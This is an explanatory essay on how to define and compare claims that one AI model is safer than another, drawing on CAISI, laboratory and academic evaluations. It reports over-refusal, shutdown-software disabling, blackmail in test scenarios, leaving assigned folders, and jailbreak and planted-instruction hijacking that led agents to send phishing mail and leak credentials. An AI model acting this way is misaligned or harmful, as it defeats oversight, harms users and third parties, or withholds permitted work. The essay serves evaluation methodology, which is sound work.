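# How to define and pre-register claims that one AI model is safer than another

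## What a claim that one model is safer than another asserts

A comparative safety claim states that one AI model or system is safer, less harmful or no more dangerous than another. Developers make such claims about their new releases, and governments make them about the products of rival countries. The model is the trained network, and the system is the model plus its instructions, filters, tools and settings. The same model can behave quite differently in two systems. Claims usually name a model, but people always use, and evaluators always test, a system.

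Safety, unlike height, has no single scale. A model can refuse to help with malware and still follow a malicious instruction hidden in an email, so anyone who calls it "safer" than another model has decided, explicitly or implicitly, how much each of those behaviours matters.

### A government comparison

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Thirteen of the evaluation's 19 benchmarks measured performance, but two of the headline findings were about security.

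One finding concerned jailbreaking, the use of specially worded prompts to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The other concerned agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In agent hijacking, as CAISI explains it, an attacker plants malicious instructions in data the agent will read, such as an email or a website. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

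Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick concluded from the results, in the press release, that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI's evaluators had declined to draw that conclusion. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted their disclaimer that including a model in the report does not "assert their superiority over any other model".

CAISI has kept publishing comparisons. Its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model from another Chinese developer, covered safety again and called the results on safeguards and security "mixed".

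### How a test produces a number

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. CAISI's benchmark for cyber safeguards, for example, has 30 requests for help with offensive hacking, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorized purpose. Benchmarks for agents are more elaborate. AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that CAISI used in earlier hijacking tests, simulates four settings (an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking) and gives the agent mock tools in each.

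The harness is the software that presents the items to the model, gives it tools and records what it does. Its settings can change a score substantially. According to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*, OpenAI reported 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, while CAISI measured 63% for a model with the same name, about 12 points lower. CAISI's researchers named several possible reasons, including different data sets, token budgets (how much text the model may process), available tools and randomness. Many published comparisons between different models rest on smaller gaps.

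A judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, then decides whether each response counts as a failure. In symbols, the judge is a function J that takes a prompt P and the response R and returns 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used models as judges and counted the responses they marked "fully compliant". It also scored how much relevant detail each response contained, because a model can answer a jailbreak prompt without giving useful information. On malicious cyber requests, the best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

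The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that an attacker achieves against a system, as the judge sees it, under a stated rule for counting attempts. With one attempt at each of n goals it is just the average of the judge's verdicts:

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ; Pᵢ)

The counting rule matters as much as the formula. For its cyber benchmark, CAISI reported each model's result under whichever of 30 public jailbreaks was most effective against that model. An average over all 30 would normally be lower, even though the model is the same.

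A rank correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two tests agree on the order of the same group of models. If there are no ties, Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. If two tests rank four models the same way except that they swap the top two, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. If one test completely reverses the other's order, the correlation is -1.

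### What the sentence leaves open

"A is safer than B" has blanks in it, and the CAISI evaluations show how much depends on filling them.

First, a safety claim applies to a particular version of a model. The figures of 94% and 12 times are for R1-0528, which CAISI described as DeepSeek's most secure model. An otherwise careful MeriTalk article attributed them to DeepSeek's "most current" model, which was V3.1.

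Settings can matter even more than versions. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (Geo News, 2026) reports on tests of the later DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 by Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety group. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned that a shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Fangcun also found the model better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, but a comparison on shutdown could favor either model if only one had the extra instruction.

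CAISI deliberately made a similar choice in its GLM-5.2 assessment, and described it. It tested the American models with their developers' filters on, as the public gets them. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so CAISI ran it on its own servers without additional filters, as a person hosting it privately would. It did not test the version that Z.ai serves to customers, and warned that results there might differ. For the capability tests, it turned off the American models' system-level filters. "Opus 4.8" therefore refers to two different systems in the same assessment. I don't think this is a flaw, since each setup suits its question, but anyone who combines the two results in a sentence has to make clear which system each result describes.

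A safety comparison also depends on which harm is measured, and the results for GLM-5.2 don't support a single ordering of models. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 malicious cyber requests but none of the ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits as an agent. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models and much more often than the American ones. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it.

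The claim also has to state who is harmed and under what kind of use or attack. A hijacked agent mostly hurts the person or company that deployed it, while a model that helps write malware hurts strangers. A bank that wants an agent to read its mail and an official worried about cybercrime could therefore prefer different models after reading the same results. The official also has to consider attackers who modify the model itself. CAISI tested only attacks by prompt. It noted that people who host an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so it called its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

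The claim also needs to specify the method of measurement, including the benchmarks. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about as capable as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, but only about as capable as eight-month-old ones on CAISI's own set. CAISI said it had committed to its overall set beforehand, which is a partial form of pre-registration, the practice of recording the measures and the decision rule before the results are known. Sometimes the two models are given different tests. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, completed three of 13 simulated cyberattacks at least once and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10, but notes that the two sets of tests were not identical.

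Finally, the claim asserts how large the difference is. "Twelve times more likely" fits both 12% against 1%, a gap of 11 points, and 60% against 5%, a gap of 55. CAISI's press release gives the ratio without the rates. Press accounts give some rates, though for other models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports 37% for R1 against 4% for the American models on attempts to steal two-factor login codes, a ratio of about nine. (The article calls for some caution, because it also says CAISI ran every model from local weights, which cannot be right for GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public.) Cybernews reports 48% for V3.1 against 0% for GPT-5 on sending phishing emails, which cannot be expressed as a ratio because it would require dividing by zero.

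### Descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims

Even with every blank filled, a comparative sentence can make claims of quite different strength. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses an analogy from medicine to distinguish three kinds of claim.

Suppose doctors randomly assign patients to the standard treatment or a new one. After three years, 40% of the patients on the standard treatment are alive, compared with 65% of those on the new one. The statement that a larger share survived on the new treatment is a descriptive claim. It is indisputable, but it covers only the patients in the trial.

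A doctor deciding how to treat the next patient needs an inferential claim, that the difference also holds in a wider population. She wants to compare the expected three-year survival of all such patients under each treatment. This is α_T = E[Y^T(3)] for the new treatment and α_C = E[Y^C(3)] for the standard one, where Y is 1 for a patient who survives three years and 0 for one who does not. Each α is an estimand, the exact quantity in a stated population that she hopes the trial estimates. The observed 0.65 and 0.40 are only estimates of these quantities.

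How good the estimates are depends partly on the number of patients. With 20 patients in each group, a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about -0.05 to 0.55, so the new treatment might be no better than the standard one. With 200 in each group, it runs from about 0.16 to 0.34. But more patients would not have helped if the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, because those are different estimands. Chouldechova and colleagues make comparable estimands one of their two conditions for comparing attack success rates.

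The claim that the new treatment is superior goes further because it is evaluative. Superiority depends on survival and side effects, and on a broad reading also on cost and access. More survival data cannot settle how much those other factors should count.

In the paper, the same two rates, 0.65 and 0.40, are for two jailbreaking methods tried on one system. A safety claim instead compares two systems under one set of attacks, and the system with the lower rate is the safer one. CAISI's comparison of 94% with 8% can be read as three claims. The descriptive claim is that the percentages differ on those requests, under that jailbreak. The inferential claim is that R1-0528 would also comply far more often with the requests real criminals make, under the jailbreaks they use. This depends on whether the test requests and jailbreak resemble what criminals do, since a gap of 86 points is far too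 large to be chance, even with 30 requests per model. The evaluative claim is that the American models are safer, which depends on treating compliance with malicious requests as the harm that counts. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusal, and that other researchers increasingly question this. One could also define a failure as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, so a precise definition alone does not make a measure of safety sound.

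*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses only two categories, descriptive and normative. It counts a claim as normative if a paper's abstract, conclusion or policy implications use it to argue for a deployment decision, or to argue that a risk threshold has been crossed or a safeguard is adequate. The test is how people are likely to use the claim, regardless of intent, which makes it stricter for anyone who publishes numbers with a disclaimer. CAISI disclaimed any assertion of superiority, but its release put the numbers beside a Cabinet secretary's warning against foreign AI, so they would be hard to defend as descriptive under this test. The three-way division is still more useful for checking a claim, because it isolates the inferential step, where a larger or better-chosen sample can help.

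### One developer's sentence

Developers' claims can be broken down in the same way. Anthropic's research post *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. It added that "these attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models in our testing". Anthropic develops Claude, so it was comparing a competitor's model with its own.

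Most of the sentence is descriptive. "These attacks did not succeed" reports a count of zero, and "in our testing" limits that count to what Anthropic tried. A count of zero is stronger evidence when there were more attempts. By a common rule of thumb, if none of n independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate is about 3/n, which is 10% after 30 attempts and 1% after 300.

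The claim becomes inferential if a reader takes "Claude models" to include versions or settings that Anthropic did not test, or takes "these attacks" to mean attacks in general. The wording does not require either reading. But an attacker who fails with a simple technique will probably try another, and the sentence contains no information about what happens then.

"Safeguarded" identifies the system under test as a Claude model with its protections in place. It also suggests that those protections are good enough to deserve the name. The post makes that judgment openly elsewhere, calling GLM-5.3's safeguards "lax" and saying that Z.ai released the model without "meaningful" ones. The word matters because the models' underlying capabilities were close. The Straits Times reports that in Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts and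 Anthropic's Mythos did so in 14%. The Claude model was slightly more dangerous on that measure, and Anthropic's case that its models are safer rests on the safeguards and on its control over who can use the models.

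## The separate measures inside "less harmful than"

Anthropic's claim about GLM-5.3 depended on the difference between what a model can do and what it will do when a stranger asks. "Less harmful than" can compare two models in either of these ways, or in at least five others. Each comparison needs its own test, and the model that does better on one test can do worse on another.

Two hypothetical models, A and B, illustrate this. A has a 2% chance of complying with any harmful request each time it receives one. B always complies with the same 6% of harmful requests and never with the rest. If testers send each model 1,000 different harmful requests once, A fails about 20 times and B 60 times. Ten of A's failures are severe and 10 are mild, while 2 of B's are severe and 58 are mild. Instructions that an attacker plants in a document or web page succeed 1% of the time on A and 4% on B. A also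 refuses 12% of harmless requests, and B refuses 3%.

### Ability, tendency and compliance

Ability to cause harm is how much a system could contribute to a harmful project without safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) applies the idea to large-scale harms such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. On this measure a weaker model is safer, so a model that knows no chemistry scores very well for chemical weapons even if its developer did no safety work.

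Tendency is the probability that a system does something harmful that no user asked for and no attacker arranged. To measure it, testers have to build situations in which a harmful act is possible, then count how often the model commits it. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one set of fictional scenarios where blackmail was possible, OpenAI's o3 resorted to it in 9% of samples and its o4-mini in 1%. The paper doesn't offer these figures as a ranking. Models that didn't blackmail often did something else objectionable, and the researchers think such scenarios are best for proving that a behaviour exists.

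*AcademiClaw* (2026), a benchmark of agent tasks that students set, measures whether an agent stays inside its assigned folder. Two Claude models scored 83 to 85 on this and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 31.6. On each of the other four safety dimensions, the six models were within about ten points of each other. Most of Gemini's 217 high-severity violations involved files outside the folder. Whether opening such a file does any damage depends on what is in it, so the 53-point gap in folder scores could reflect a much smaller gap in harm.

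Compliance is the probability that a system carries out a harmful request when a user makes it without tricks. "Carries out" needs a definition too, because many responses are neither a refusal nor any real help. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of Google's open-weight Gemma models, found that counting every non-refusal as a success overstated harmful success by a factor of 2 to 3 when the researchers tried attacks on the model they had developed them against. The factor was 6 to 16 when they tried the same attacks on another generation. Because the overstatement varies this much, a loose definition can change the order of two models as well as exaggerate both rates.

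### Resistance to attacks and to planted instructions

Resistance to attack is how well a model withstands the same harmful requests when a user wraps them in a jailbreak. Testers usually report it as an attack success rate, where lower is safer. A model's compliance with plain requests can be a poor guide to it. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash had similar success rates when testers asked for harmful content directly (4.33% and 3.33%), but very different rates under jailbreaks (33.07% and 1.73%). Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 3 Flash on direct requests (2.33%) and worse under jailbreaks (3.53%), though gaps that small could easily be noise.

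CAISI measured resistance to planted instructions in its agent-hijacking tests. The user's request is harmless, and the attack succeeds if the agent does what the attacker wanted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Participants tried to make the agent act harmfully without leaving any sign of it in its final reply. They succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

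An attack can fail to make a model follow planted instructions and still keep it from completing the user's task. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed planted instructions in 8.4% of cases, compared with 26.3% for GPT-5. But the share of users' own tasks that Haiku completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the attacks were present. The attack success rate does not include this drop, which might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt a company's work.

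### Severity and harm in actual use

A severity measure needs a scale and a denominator. Half of A's failures are severe, compared with about 3% of B's. Per 1,000 harmful requests, A has 10 severe failures and B has 2. B is safer by both measures, but the choice of denominator can change which model looks safer. A model whose only failure in 1,000 requests was severe would look worse than A per failure and far better per request. Counting per request is better because extra mild failures lower the share of failures that are severe without helping the victims of the severe ones.

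The severity scale is harder to settle. In one experiment, Bowman and colleagues had Claude rate harmful outputs from 0 to 10 for how concerning they were, then added up the ratings within each category of harm. In such a sum, ten outputs rated 1 count as much as one output rated 10. Judging between A and B requires deciding how many mild failures count as much as a severe one, and no test can determine that.

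Harm in actual use also depends on how many people use a model and what they use it for. If N is the number of requests, qₖ the share of them that are of kind k, pₖ the probability of a failure on that kind and sₖ the average harm such a failure does, then

H = N × Σ qₖ pₖ sₖ

Safety tests estimate p, and occasionally s. The other two terms come from a developer's usage records. Suppose A is more popular and receives 4 million harmful requests a year, while B receives 1 million. A then fails 80,000 times a year and B 60,000 times, even though B's failure rate is three times as high. Of these failures, 40,000 of A's and 2,000 of B's are severe.

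Published comparisons mostly measure only p. Bowman and colleagues studied what models would try to do if they had the chance, and deliberately left out how often the chance arises. OpenAI (2025), which ran the other half of the same exercise, likewise warned against reading its results as "directly representative of real-world misbehavior". A developer would also need usage data to claim that its model does less harm in the world, and not just in tests.

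### Average or worst case

Each of these measures can describe a system's average behaviour or its behaviour where it does worst. To measure worst-case behaviour under jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 ways and scored only the most harmful tenth of the attempts. The score, called Goodness@0.1, is the average for those attempts of one minus the "badness" that an automated judge assigns.

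If every failure has a badness of 1, A scores 0.98 on an ordinary average and 0.80 on the worst tenth, while B scores 0.94 and 0.40. A's lead grows from 0.04 on the average to 0.40 on the worst tenth. But if a mild failure has a badness of only 0.1, B leads on the worst tenth by 0.92 to 0.89.

"Worst case" can also mean the single request on which a model is weakest. By that measure A is safer, because it has at most a 2% chance of complying with any given request in one try, whereas B complies with 6% of requests every time. The comparison changes if a criminal can keep asking, because A will eventually comply with any request, while B will keep refusing the other 94%.

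### Before or after safeguards

Testers can examine a model with or without its safeguards. Bowen and colleagues define a pre-mitigation model as one that never refuses a request. The developer may have to make such a model specially, because developers often train a model to refuse and to be useful at the same time. A post-mitigation model has refusal training, filters or both.

Bowen and colleagues argue that companies should report results for both versions, because each result is hard to interpret without the other. If the model has no dangerous abilities and refuses dangerous requests, its developer can probably release even the weights. If it lacks the abilities but complies readily, it may be safe for now, though the same safeguards would be inadequate for a more capable successor. If it has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses, the developer may be justified in offering it through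 a controlled service, provided the developer protects the weights from theft. If it has dangerous abilities and complies, the developer should strengthen the safeguards before any release.

They tested this on four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that are mild enough for models to answer but still indicate dangerous knowledge. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe.

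| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 and GPT-4o look equally dangerous in the first column and very different in the second. With o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro it is the other way round. Someone who trusts the safeguards would call those two about level, and someone who expects attackers to get past them would prefer Gemini. The compliance figures are rough, since 10% to 15% of 39 requests is only four to six responses. In a shorter account, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), the authors add that the thresholds they used to sort the models, 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, are arbitrary.

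Which version matters more depends mainly on who can access the model. Relying on the second column is hard to justify for open-weight models, because anyone can remove their refusals. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI developers must give outside evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safety mitigations.

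Many tests fall somewhere in between. For their joint exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some of the filters around their models but left the models' refusal training unchanged. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) compared 121 models with the providers' filters on, because that is how users encounter them.

### Absolute harm or added harm

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds to what would have happened without it. For example, a model that explains how to pick a lock may add no marginal risk if a burglar could have learned the same thing from a library book. Meta relied on this idea when it stated that it had not detected "a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from its open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. Bowen and colleagues object that the statement doesn't specify whether Meta tested the model before or after safeguards. It also doesn't specify the baseline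 for the uplift, which could be a search engine, an older model or nothing at all.

Philosophers and computer scientists have worked out what "would have happened without it" has to mean. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, consider an agent who takes action a in circumstances x, with outcome y. They compare this with a default action ā, which might have led to some other outcome y*. With U for how good an outcome is for the person affected, the harm is

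h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y*. In words, one takes everything known about the case, works out how likely each outcome would have been under the default, and adds up the losses. For a model release, a is releasing the model and ā might be withholding it.

The max{0, …} keeps gains from cancelling losses. Suppose a release leads to five frauds that would not otherwise have happened and prevents five others of the same size. The total number of frauds is unchanged, but five people are worse off because of the release, and the formula counts all five.

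*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of well-being where Richens and colleagues use a default action. Under its definition, roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and causes this outcome instead of a better one. Richens and colleagues show that, in simple cases, their definition matches this one when they take the largest harm over all alternative actions and apply a cut-off for well-being.

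This difference can decide whether a developer's release counts as harmful. Suppose a company releases a model with weak filters, and a swindler uses it to rob someone. If the company had withheld the model, the swindler would have used a competitor's and the robbery would still have happened. If the company had released it with strong filters, he would have tried it, been refused and given up. If the default action is withholding the model, the release did no harm. Under the account that considers every alternative, it did, because a better option was available. A company that claims a low marginal risk has usually chosen the default itself, so readers should check whether the alternatives included releasing the model with better safeguards.

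Evidence is also a problem, because nobody can observe the same case both with and without the model. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with a much simpler situation, in which software helps an expert make predictions and the result is compared with what the expert would have predicted alone. Even there, the paper can generally only put bounds on the average harm, and only under certain assumptions. If 10% of experts make a mistake with the tool and 10% without it, the tool may have harmed nobody, or it may have misled up to 10% of the experts while preventing mistakes by an equal number of others.

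Marginal risk can reverse the order of A and B. If everything B reveals in its 60 failures is already in public textbooks, B adds nothing, while A's 20 failures may add something. That is a good reason to care about added harm, but the main danger in measuring it is a baseline that moves. If each of ten successive models makes some attack 5% more likely to succeed than the previous model did, no single release adds much, but the tenth makes the attack 63% more likely to succeed than it was before the first. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU code excuses developers from external evaluation if their model is already proven "comparably safe". This could allow the same drift if each model only has to match the previous one. Fixing the baseline at one date avoids this drift.

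### Refusals of harmless requests

People disagree about whether refusing harmless requests, or over-refusal, belongs in a safety comparison at all.

The argument for including over-refusal is that a comparison that counts only harmful responses would put a model that refuses everything in first place, even though refusals can also do harm. In one of Bowman and colleagues' simulations, o3 acted as a security assistant and declined to review a document, check out a branch of code or set up access controls on a network. A real company with that assistant would be less secure. Deniz and colleagues list over-refusal as a component of safety and describe it as a failure of availability, like a service that is down when people need it. In their tests, Claude 3.5 scored 99.3 out of 100 for handling harmful requests but refused about one in three harmless ones.

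The argument against counting needless refusals is that most of them annoy the user and hurt nobody, so a score that includes them no longer measures harm. *SAGE* (2026), for example, combines safety and usefulness in one score. GPT-5 nano scored lowest, at 0.84 compared with nearly 1.00 for Claude Haiku 4.5, even though it complied with only about 2% of harmful requests. Its score was low mostly because it was less useful on harmless tasks and often failed to point users to a safe alternative. When *SAGE* instead ranked the four GPT models by how safely they handled unsafe requests, GPT-5 nano came second, ahead of GPT-5.5.

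Some refusals are also hard to classify. On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini declined fewer and made up more answers. The questions were harmless, but a refusal was safer for anyone who would have acted on a false answer.

Deniz and colleagues find that models which resist jailbreaks better tend to refuse harmless requests more often, with a correlation of -0.39 between jailbreak resistance and willingness to answer. That leaves about 85% of the variation unexplained, so developers don't necessarily have to trade one for the other. But where a trade does occur, averaging the two scores hides it. It seems best to report over-refusal separately, always next to the harm figures, so that readers can see both numbers and combine them if they want to. It also seems best to count a refusal as a safety failure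 only when someone can show that it caused harm.

### Where A and B stand, and real models that change places

| Measure | A | B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to cause harm | unknown | unknown | open |
| Unprompted tendency | unknown | unknown | open |
| Compliance with harmful requests, one try | 2% | 6% | A |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | unknown | unknown | open |
| Success of planted instructions | 1% | 4% | A |
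| Severe failures per 1,000 harmful requests | 10 | 2 | B |
| Mild failures per 1,000 harmful requests | 10 | 58 | A |
| Chance of success on the weakest request, one try | 2% | 100% | A |
| Harm in actual use | depends on users | depends on users | open |
| Harmless requests refused (contested) | 12% | 3% | B (lower cost) |

Each developer could truthfully advertise its model as the safer one. Model A leads on more rows, but that proves little, because anyone can add rows by splitting a measure into smaller ones.

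Real models also rank differently on different measures. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. In OpenAI's tests, Claude Opus 4 did slightly better than o3 at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk it out of them, and o3 did better against jailbreaks. Neither lead is very secure. OpenAI's testers had originally written the conversations in the first test to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which gave Claude an advantage. On the main jailbreak test, OpenAI checked the failures by hand and concluded that errors by the automated judge accounted for most of the gap. In one case, the judge had failed Opus 4 for giving a prejudiced landlord lawful advice about screening tenants.

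Anthropic's half contains a similar reversal. o3 was less willing than Opus 4 to help simulated users do harm, but it refused needlessly more often than any other model, in about 4% of conversations compared with under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. o3's advantage over the Claude models on misuse disappeared when Bowman and colleagues used a different automated auditor.

Deniz and colleagues report scores for a newer pair of models, GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 97.5 for handling plainly harmful requests and GPT-5 scored 95.6, so the older model was slightly safer on that measure. Against jailbreaks, GPT-4o scored 51.4 and GPT-5 scored 90.2. Both models took the same tests, so this is a cleaner comparison than the exchange between the laboratories. Still, GPT-4o's lead is under two points, and a reader could reasonably call the models equal on plainly harmful requests and GPT-5 far safer against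 jailbreaks.

Which of two agents is safer can depend on who is attacking. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attacked agents in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and PayPal, and used programs to check whether each attack had worked, for instance whether money had moved. Planted instructions succeeded 55.7% of the time on an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro and 46.7% on one built on GPT-5.2. When the user was the attacker, the rates were 47.9% for the Gemini agent and 58.8% for the GPT-5.2 agent. A company would therefore choose GPT-5.2 if it were worried about malicious emails and Gemini if it were worried about attacks by its own customers.

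But each agent ran in its own developer's harness. When Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 in the OpenClaw harness instead, its rates dropped to 35.6% for planted instructions and 38.6% for malicious users. Both are lower than the Gemini agent's rates, so the reversal disappears.

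## When two failure rates can be compared

A large gap between two published rates can come entirely from how the tests were run, as GPT-5.2's change of harness showed. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The estimands must be comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each measured rate must validly measure its own estimand, which they call measurement validity.

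### What each rate is a rate of

To pin down an estimand, Chouldechova and colleagues adapt the threat model, which in computer security describes what an attacker wants and is able to do. Their version consists of a success criterion, a distribution of goals and a set of conditions. The success criterion s takes a request and a response, and returns 1 if the response really is the behaviour the testers want to prevent and 0 if it isn't. The goal distribution D specifies which harmful requests attackers make, and how often. The conditions C cover the rest, such as how many tries the attacker gets, what he knows about the system and which settings he can change. For one try at each request, the estimand is

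α = Pr[s(L(P); P) = 1]

where L(P) is the response of system L to a request P drawn from D, under the conditions C.

Nobody can observe s or D directly, so testers use a judge in place of s and a finite list of prompts in place of D. Both substitutes can be poor. A developer who wants to know how often a model breaks the company's policy uses the judge's violation rate mainly as evidence of the true rate.

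Two tests can have comparable estimands even if their procedures differ in detail. For example, CAISI reports the result for the most effective of 30 jailbreaks, which might be a different one for each of two models. The two figures still measure the same thing because the imagined attacker has the same 30 to choose from. But one model's failure rate on biology requests doesn't measure the same thing as another's on hacking requests. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers rarely calibrate the difficulty of prompts across types of harm, so the higher rate may only reflect easier prompts.

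Readers often find it hard to check any of this. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed jailbreaking studies and found that papers frequently define the attack success rate ambiguously and omit its computation from the published code. The figures usually cannot be corrected afterwards unless the researchers logged every attempt.

### Repeated attempts

The number of tries is an easy condition to overlook, and it can reverse a comparison by itself. Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

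1 − (1 − p)^K

In these terms, model A has p = 0.02 for every harmful request, and model B has p = 1 for 6% of requests and p = 0 for the rest.

| What counts as a success | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single try | 2% | 6% |
| At least one success in 3 tries | 5.9% | 6% |
| At least one success in 4 tries | 7.8% | 6% |
| At least one success in 10 tries | 18% | 6% |
| At least one success in 100 tries | 87% | 6% |
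| Success on all of 10 tries | practically 0% | 6% |

Model A is safer than model B against an attacker who gives up after three tries, but less safe against a more persistent one. If one laboratory tested A with ten tries and another tested B with one, they would publish failure rates of 18% for A and 6% for B. If they instead tested A with one try and B with ten, the rates would be 2% for A and 6% for B.

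The formula applies to each request separately. Applying it to B's average rate of 6% gives 46% after ten tries, but the true figure is still 6%. The rate for a set of requests is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K over those requests, so it depends on how p varies across requests as well as on its mean.

Real models presumably fall somewhere between A and B. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of p across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The success rate after a large number N of tries is then approximately

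1 − [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × N^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. A small a means that many requests have almost no chance of succeeding, so the rate climbs slowly. With a = 0.4 and b = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the rate is 9% on one try, about 74% after 100 tries and 89% after 1,000. If every request had the same 9% chance, the rate after 100 tries would already be above 99.9%.

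Feng and colleagues call it a "fragile" intuition that whatever leads on one try will lead on many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack they tested had a lower success rate than another on a single try but a higher one by 15 tries. They compared two attacks on one model, but the same arithmetic applies to two models under one attack. Using only 100 tries per request, their method also predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with 12 points for the baseline method.

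Some published comparisons mix different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack on Llama 2 13B Chat and 0.31 for an established one, and concluded that theirs was more effective. Huang's team generated 392 responses per request for their own attack, eight under each of 49 settings, and had a scoring model pick the most promising one. They generated a single response per request for the established attack. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of 392 responses will succeed. The two figures therefore can't show which attack is better.

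Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2, drawing 49 responses per request under each setting. The success rate of a single response stayed at about 0.2 under nearly all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose considerably as the settings made the model's output more random. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, which made at least one success in 49 tries much more likely for those requests.

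They also asked Llama 2 7B Chat each of 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times with no attack at all. At least one of the 50 responses succeeded for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, which also counted the best of about 50 tries, the most effective of 17 attacks reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only a rough comparison. Much of an attack's apparent success may come from repeated tries.

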